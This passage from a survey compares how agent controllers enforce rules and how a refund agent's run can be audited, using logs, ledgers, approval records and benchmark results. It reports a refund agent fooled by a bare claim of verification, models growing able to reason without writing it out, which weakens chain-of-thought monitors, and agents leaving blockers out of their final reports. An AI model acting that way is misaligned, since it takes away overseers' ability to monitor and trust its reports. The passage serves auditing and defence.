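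*Skills*, which nine of the eleven systems support, are also mainly text, though code can control when they are offered. OpenClaw, for instance, hides a skill if the computer lacks a program the skill needs. A script inside a skill runs as written, but only if the model calls it. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, writes and revises its own skills after finishing tasks, much as Voyager did. Gemini CLI has a separate agent propose skills from past sessions and puts them in an inbox for the user to review.

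*Hooks* are pieces of code that the controller runs at set moments, such as before a tool call or when the agent tries to stop. Nine of the eleven systems have them. In Mistral Vibe, a hook can refuse a call, rewrite its inputs or add a note to the prompt. A refusal is binding, but the model can ignore a note. The user has to write any checks that the hooks perform.

*Permission checks* are the most developed form of enforcement. Codex compares commands with written rules that allow them, forbid them or require approval. When a command needs approval, a separate model can review it first. Code enforces that model's judgement and blocks the command if the model times out or gives an unreadable answer. Codex also uses the operating system to restrict which files and network connections a command can reach.

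These checks mostly evaluate the command, not whether the task still requires it. A permission rule could make every payment wait for a person's approval, but it wouldn't check whether the shop had already refunded the headphones. A shop could use hooks to check the agent's actions against a ledger, but it would still have to build the ledger and the matcher.

*Saved sessions* don't rely on the model to record anything, because the controller writes them. OpenHands appends every event to a permanent log, from which a user can resume a run or start a new branch. OpenCode comes a little closer to a ledger. It stores jobs for helper agents and pending compactions as entries in the conversation log, so they survive a restart, and its loop handles them one at a time. But these are the controller's own tasks, and the log has no similar entry for an email that the agent owes a customer.

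Hermes comes closest to an enforced completion check. If the agent has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence from a test or similar check, the controller makes it continue. StateM's exit conditions apply the same kind of check to any condition a user writes down.

### Prompts that promise enforcement

A prompt can describe a check that the code doesn't perform. OpenCode's prompt includes a warning that the editing tool "will error if you attempt an edit without reading the file", but Barbaste and colleagues found no code in the tool that tracks which files the model has read. The warning is therefore only an instruction to the model, though a developer who saw only the prompt would think the tool enforced it.

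Ark, a small coding agent for teaching and research, has the same rule in its prompt. Valente added it after seeing the model patch files it had never read (*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026). Ark enforces other limits in code. The agent can reach only a temporary copy of the project, its test tool always runs the same command, and the controller validates each patch and asks the user before applying it.

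Instructions can also change quickly. In April 2026, every prompt in the study that mentioned the version-control system Git included an instruction not to commit changes unless asked. By July, Mistral Vibe's prompt included instructions for committing, and the prompt for the newest Codex models no longer mentioned the subject. Anyone relying on the old instruction would have lost that protection in an update.

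### Limits of reading code

Valente also compared Ark with Codex CLI and OpenCode and found that all three have a ReAct-style while loop in which the model chooses the next tool. The comparison adds little to Rombaut's count, because Valente took the entries for Codex CLI and OpenCode from Rombaut and designed Ark as a ReAct agent. Barbaste and colleagues provide a better check, because they read later versions of six of Rombaut's agents themselves. They found the basic loop in five, with Aider again the exception.

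Neither large study ran the agents on tasks, so neither shows that the common design works best. Rombaut used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a rough measure of adoption. OpenCode had 135,000 and Prometheus about 1,000, but these counts don't show which one repairs more bugs. Users may choose an agent for its price, its interface or the model that comes with it. Valente did test Ark, which solved 8 of 10 small tasks with one attempt at each, but didn't run the other two agents on them.

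Rombaut chose agents for variety and removed near-duplicates, so finding ReAct in seven of 13 doesn't mean that about half of all coding agents use it. Developers also copy one another, so eleven similar products represent fewer than eleven independent decisions. Codex uses the same names for its hook events as Claude Code, and comments in Hermes's code credit OpenCode and Codex for some of its methods.

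Source code shows which features a product has, but not which ones its users have switched on. Hermes can halt an agent after eight identical failed calls, but this feature is off by default. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is also optional. The code changes quickly too. Codex grew from about 621,000 lines to 1.12 million between April and July 2026.

### Salesforce's refund agent

Companies that automate business procedures describe a different design. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* explains how Salesforce came to build Agent Graph, the system that controls its customer-service agents. An engineer testing an early refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund.

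Agent Graph represents a procedure as task nodes and the transitions between them. Some transitions can't happen until a validation check passes. In the refund procedure, the agent starts at an identity node and can't move to the refund node until a verification function returns success. The model can still choose how to ask for an order number, but the function determines whether the customer is verified. Mui recommends asking how much interpretation each step can tolerate, and the identity check can tolerate none.

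This would stop the agent from refunding an unverified customer. It wouldn't by itself stop a second $140 refund to a verified customer, and Mui describes no record of which refunds the agent has already paid. A model, often a small one trained for the job, still routes each request to a specialised agent and can choose the wrong one.

Mui's article is Salesforce's account of what it built and why. It doesn't compare the graph with any other design, so it isn't evidence that the graph works better. The comparisons by Dennis and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues reach different conclusions on that question.

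### Why the designs may differ

A loop that tries something, reads the error and tries again suits bug fixing well. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually doesn't know which files the agent will need to open or how many attempts it will take, so it is hard to write a useful list of states in advance. Tests take little effort to run, and mistakes are often easy to undo. Cline and OpenCode save snapshots of the project as they work, so the user can return to an earlier version.

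A shop already has a procedure for refunds, so much of the graph exists before a programmer starts. No quick test shows whether the customer asked for a payment, and the shop may not recover money paid by mistake. Mui also notes that a mistake in coding help does little harm, but one in a business process can move money or leak data.

Some details of the coding agents fit this explanation. The three agents with fixed stages in Rombaut's sample (Agentless, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus) all resolve reported issues, a narrow job that suits a standard procedure. Coding agents also enforce rules more strictly where a mistake is hard to reverse. For example, Hermes blocks twelve kinds of destructive command, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has told it to approve everything else.

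Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests choosing a controller by what the agent can do rather than by its industry. A coding agent that can change a live customer database needs some of the refund agent's guards, while a shop's agent that only looks up delivery times may need little more than a loop.

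## What can be audited after a run under each design

Tests can show that a coding agent's patch works, however the agent arrived at it. But if someone questions a $140 refund months after a shop paid it, an auditor has to reconstruct what happened from whatever the controller stored.

### Five records of one refund

All the designs call a model repeatedly, so each can keep a transcript. The table shows what each design's own record adds to it, assuming the controller saves that record in full. In this run, the agent refunded the headphones and the customer decided to keep the kettle, but the agent stopped before sending the email.

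| | ReAct: transcript | Reflexion: lessons | Voyager: skill code and versions | Flat state machine: transition log | Obligation tracking: ledger and receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample entry | Refund headphones, $140; result: reference 7731 | "Check for an existing refund before paying" | `refund_item`, version 3, run for the headphones | Approve → Pay; guard passed at 14:02 | R1: submitted → accepted; approval A; reference 7731 |
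| What happened? | Every call and result | Nothing more about this run | Which code ran | When each stage began and ended | Which payment settled which refund |
| Why? | The model's thoughts | Advice the model had in its prompt | Why the approval request came first, but not why the model chose the function | Which condition opened the payment stage | Which request and approval the payment answers, as the matcher read them |
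| Was it permitted? | Only by comparing the conversation with the policy | As for the transcript | For rules in the code, if the model used the function | For the order of stages, but not for the item | For every rule that has a guard |
| What is still owed? | The auditor must work it out | The auditor must work it out | The auditor must work it out | The confirmation stage is unfinished | E is ready, R2 is cancelled |
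| Can someone replay it? | With saved model and tool responses | Also needs the lessons as they stood that day | Also needs the version of each skill | Auditor can recompute the transitions from the logged events | Auditor can recompute each status from the messages and receipts |

The designs differ most in what they record about unfinished work. With only a transcript, the auditor has to read the whole conversation to learn that the customer is owed an email and not a kettle refund. The state machine's log shows that the email is owed but not what happened to the refund, while the ledger has a row for each.

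Lessons and skills also create an auditing problem because they outlast the run that produced them. Suppose an agent records the lesson that refunds above $100 never work, then turns away several customers. The auditor needs to know which run produced that lesson and which later prompts included it. Ding and colleagues propose recording six properties of anything an agent stores: what authorises its use, whom or what it applies to, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. Reflexion stores lessons as a plain list, with no fields for any of these properties.

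### Finding unmet duties in a transcript

Even strong models find it hard to tell from a transcript what an agent still has to do. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* with ObligationBench, a set of 240 finished runs by coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent stopped with at least one safety-critical step undone, for a total of 339 such steps. The other half are runs of the same tasks in which the agent left nothing undone.

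In an earlier reported run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program and stopped when the relevant tests passed. It had taken no forbidden action, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login would keep working after it should have ended.

The tested models received the task and the transcript and had to list whatever the agent still needed to do.

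| Model | Unmet duties found (%) | Lists with nothing missing or wrong (%) | Clean runs recognised as clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0 | 9.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8 | 9.2 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2 | 10.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, a safety model | 5.6 | 0.8 | 83.3 |
| ObligationGuard, trained for this task | 57.5 | 21.7 | 89.2 |

The middle column covers only the runs with unmet duties. None of the 14 existing models gave a complete and correct list for more than one in ten of those runs. Three of the 14 were *guard models*, which developers train to flag unsafe content or actions, and they did worse than most general models. One of them, Llama Guard 3, reported no unmet duties in any run.

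Models missed a larger share of duties when one arose early or when several were unmet. Averaged over five models, the share of duties found fell from 42.8% when at most four actions followed the earliest duty to 25.5% when more than sixteen did. It fell from 58.3% for runs with one unmet duty to 23.6% for runs with five, and no model produced a complete list for any run with five. A ledger should help most in these cases because it records each duty when it arises, but Feng and colleagues gave no model a ledger, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

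People find the task difficult too. Two experienced software engineers reviewed draft lists written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Before discussing them, the engineers agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged whether each model's answers matched the final lists, which may have helped its own score. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which might find more.

An auditor who looked only for forbidden actions would miss many unsafe runs, because unmet duties are common. On SusVibes, a benchmark that tests code for both function and security, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 56.9% of GLM-5.3's working solutions as involving an unmet duty and 30.0% as involving a forbidden action. Identifying unmet duties can also help during a run. ObligationGuard, a small Qwen model trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, raised the share of SusVibes tasks that a coding agent completed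 securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

### Successful runs with invalid steps

A good outcome can hide a poor sequence of steps. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether each tool call in a run was valid when the agent made it, meaning that the tool existed, its arguments had the right form and its preconditions held. For example, if a refund agent tries to issue a refund before it has looked up the order number, the payment service rejects the call. The agent can then find the number and issue the refund, and the customer gets the same email as after a run without the error.

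The study compared four versions of ReAct on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox. These are the results with GPT-5.4.

| Version | BFCL: runs with an invalid call | BFCL: successful runs (%) | ToolSandbox: runs with an invalid call | ToolSandbox: successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 61 | 61 | 52 | 59 |
| Writes a plan first, with no requirement to follow it | 44 | 78 | 35 | 61 |
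| Acts on an unchecked plan | 106 | 94 | 103 | 69 |
| Acts on a plan that a second model has checked | 12 | 94 | 13 | 63 |

Agents that acted on an unchecked plan had the highest or tied for the highest success rate on both, but more than half of their runs contained an invalid call. Checking the plan first removed most of the invalid calls.

Let $q$ be the share of runs in which every call was valid, $s$ the success rate among those runs and $r$ the success rate among the rest. Then

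$$P(\text{success}) = qs + (1-q)r$$

so two agents can have the same success rate for very different reasons. With Llama 4 Maverick acting on unchecked plans, only 10 of 200 BFCL runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 succeeded after at least one invalid call. The success rate was 74%, but 93% of the successes depended on recovering from an error.

The benefit of checking plans did not carry over to customer service. On 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench with GPT-5.4, plain ReAct had the highest share of fully valid runs (95%). In a separate comparison, adding a GPT-5.4 plan checker changed that share by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and added about three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans go out of date as the customer replies.

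A valid call can still be wrong, since a second $140 refund counts as valid if the payment service accepts it.

### Checking a finished run against rules

An auditor can test the order of events by writing rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen before or after something else. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a checker for such rules. In their notation, the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment would be

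$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pay} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{email})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at this step or a later one". No gate can enforce this rule during a run, but once the run is over, the checker can give a definite answer.

Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of broken rules, the run's compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

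Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, built from simple arithmetic tools, and compared how well the models followed the procedures with how often they answered correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.87 to 0.74, but answered only 43.3% of tasks correctly. Some of the ordering errors may be harmless, since they include cases where a model ran several steps at once.

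A second test asked models where to find particular functions in 16 software projects. The checker searched the tool results for every name and file path in each answer. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got about half the answers right, but none of those correct answers passed the check. The model had apparently relied on what it remembered from training. If a shop's agent stated the refund policy from memory, its record would also lack a source for the answer, and the answer would be wrong once the policy changed.

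The checker can also pass an answer that contains nothing to check. When told to use only retrieved evidence or refuse, the larger models passed more often, mostly by refusing. Likewise, a confirmation email that lists no refunds satisfies the rule "every refund in the email has a receipt". The ledger's stricter condition, that the email list exactly the accepted refunds, would catch the omission.

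For payments, the list of broken rules is more useful than the average. If twenty rules are weighted equally, a run that breaks only the rule against paying twice still scores 0.95.

### From an approval to a payment

A supervisor's decision passes through several pieces of software before any money moves. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) followed such decisions through four records: the decision, the calls the model generated, the calls the controller ran, and the resulting change in the shop's database. An auditor can start looking for a fault at the first point where the records disagree.

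Three models each ran 100 retail cases twice, once with the user approving an action and once with the user refusing it. The models carried out none of the 300 refused actions but left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one unfinished case, GPT-6.1 Sol had approval for two cancellations, made the first and then asked again about the second. Another unfinished case was not a mistake, because the model had found a price difference and checked with the customer before going ahead.

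The software around the model can lose approved actions. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, can pause a run for approval and resume it later. In tests with parallel or branching steps, it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after resuming. The approvals were still recorded, but CrewAI had lost track of the steps waiting for them. After the researchers repaired its scheduling code, it completed all 672. The tests repeated variations on 42 tasks, so the 50% failure rate does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in one reply.

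An approval can also remain in force after its conditions are no longer met or the user has withdrawn it. In four tests of Agno, another framework, a bank customer approved a transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained. A second payment then reduced the balance, but the agent made the transfer in all four cases. In another four, the customer withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message. Each log would contain a genuine approval, so the auditor also needs a record of its conditions and any later change.

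n8n is a tool for automating office tasks. Of 59 published n8n workflows with a comparable approval step, 4 carried out the action after the user chose "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the status as "Approved", so anyone relying on that field would conclude that the user had agreed.

Deng and colleagues checked a ledger of completed work against the database for the three models' approved actions. The ledger correctly listed all 418 completed actions and left the other 8 pending. They chose the cases to expose particular risks, so a busy shop would probably find some errors that did not appear in the tests. A shop can regularly make the same comparison with its own payment records.

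### The model's account of its own work

In a ReAct transcript, the main evidence for why the agent paid is the thought it wrote beforehand. The model selects actions through internal numerical calculations, so the thought may omit something that influenced the choice or give a reason that played no part in it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also warns that this misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less useful.

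Newer models appear to be moving in that direction. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One test measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to pay a refund takes much less reasoning, so a current model could do it without writing anything down.

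OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text more accurately after pretraining also reason better without writing their reasoning out. Later training can make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

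An agent's final report has similar weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If a refund agent couldn't reach the mail service and left that out of its summary, the shop would assume the customer had received the email. A ledger would still show the email as outstanding, because no receipt had arrived.

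An auditor can still use the model's thoughts as leads. If the model wrote that the customer wanted another $140, the auditor knows which message to reread. But if the thoughts contain nothing suspicious, that is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The same caution applies to Reflexion's lessons and to any checklist that the agent ticks itself.

### What a sound log contains

The first requirement is that ordinary code writes the log, in a place the agent can't change. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, design such a log around the points where information moves, for example from a web page into the prompt, from the prompt into long-term memory, or from the agent to a tool. Each move adds a record that includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the record's contents and the previous fingerprint:

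$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone later changes the amount in record $r_i$, the fingerprints of that record and every record after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole record store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the shop should also keep a copy of a recent fingerprint somewhere else.

For the headphone refund, a useful record would hold the following.

| Part of the record | Entry for the headphone refund |
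|---|---|
| Time, step and component | 14:02, step 4, payment tool |
| Action and inputs | Refund $140 to the original card |
| Source | The customer's first message |
| Obligation | R1 |
| Approval and number of uses | A, used once |
| Checks | Amount, item and card matched by code; request matched to R1 by a model |
| Result | Reference 7731 |

The number of times an approval is used matters because a program that crashes or retries can act on it twice. The log should also mark which checks relied on a model, so the auditor knows which ones to review, and keep the prompt and output of each.

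Existing logs often lack these details. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier study that replayed saved agent runs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and general rules about outstanding duties flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In other tests they cite, automatic summaries made during compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, so a log should record which constraints each summary dropped.

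A later experiment compared log formats on 240 simulated runs. Half of the runs had a planted fault, such as a reused approval or a constraint lost in compaction. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does.

| Log | Faults detected (%) | False alarms on correct runs (%) | Faulty step identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry records of agent activity | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
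| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Their log, with checks by code only | 91.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Their log, with all checks | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

The new log's high scores are unsurprising, because it was built to record the kinds of faults that were tested. The low scores for the record of tool calls are more informative, because even a complete list of an agent's actions didn't show, for example, that the controller had lost a user's constraint. Removing the links between each piece of information and its source cut the share of faulty steps identified from 98.3% to 48.3%.

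Such a log takes little space or time. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Full transcripts and screenshots need much more space, and checks that call a model take longer.

The log should also include refused actions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a design in which agents can only propose changes and one central component accepts or rejects them. The component adds exactly one log entry for each decision and never deletes any. The entry for a rejection includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. For example, if two agents share a budget of $100,000 and propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000, the component accepts one proposal and logs that it rejected the other because the two together would exceed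 the budget. In the refund task, logging each blocked attempt to pay the $140 again would let the shop see how often its agent makes that mistake, even though no money was lost.

### Accurate logs of wrong decisions

Sterling proves that the central component always enforces its rules and records its decisions accurately, but the guarantee doesn't cover badly written rules. Elkoussy and Perez make the same point about their scores, since an agent can comply perfectly with a harmful procedure. If a programmer typed the shop's approval limit as $1,000 instead of $100, the log would show the $140 refund passing every check without a supervisor's approval.

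A matcher error can mislead an auditor in the same way. If the matcher misses the customer's decision to keep the kettle and the agent pays the $45, the ledger is wrong only in showing that the customer still wanted the money, and no fingerprint or receipt can reveal that error. A bare transcript might be more useful here because it contains the customer's words.

Auditors can look for these errors with two checks. They can compare each ledger entry with the payment service's own records to find work that the ledger wrongly lists as done. They can also take a sample of customer messages and look for the matching obligations in the ledger, which finds requests and cancellations that the matcher missed. A shop that keeps the ledger but deletes the conversations can make only the first check.
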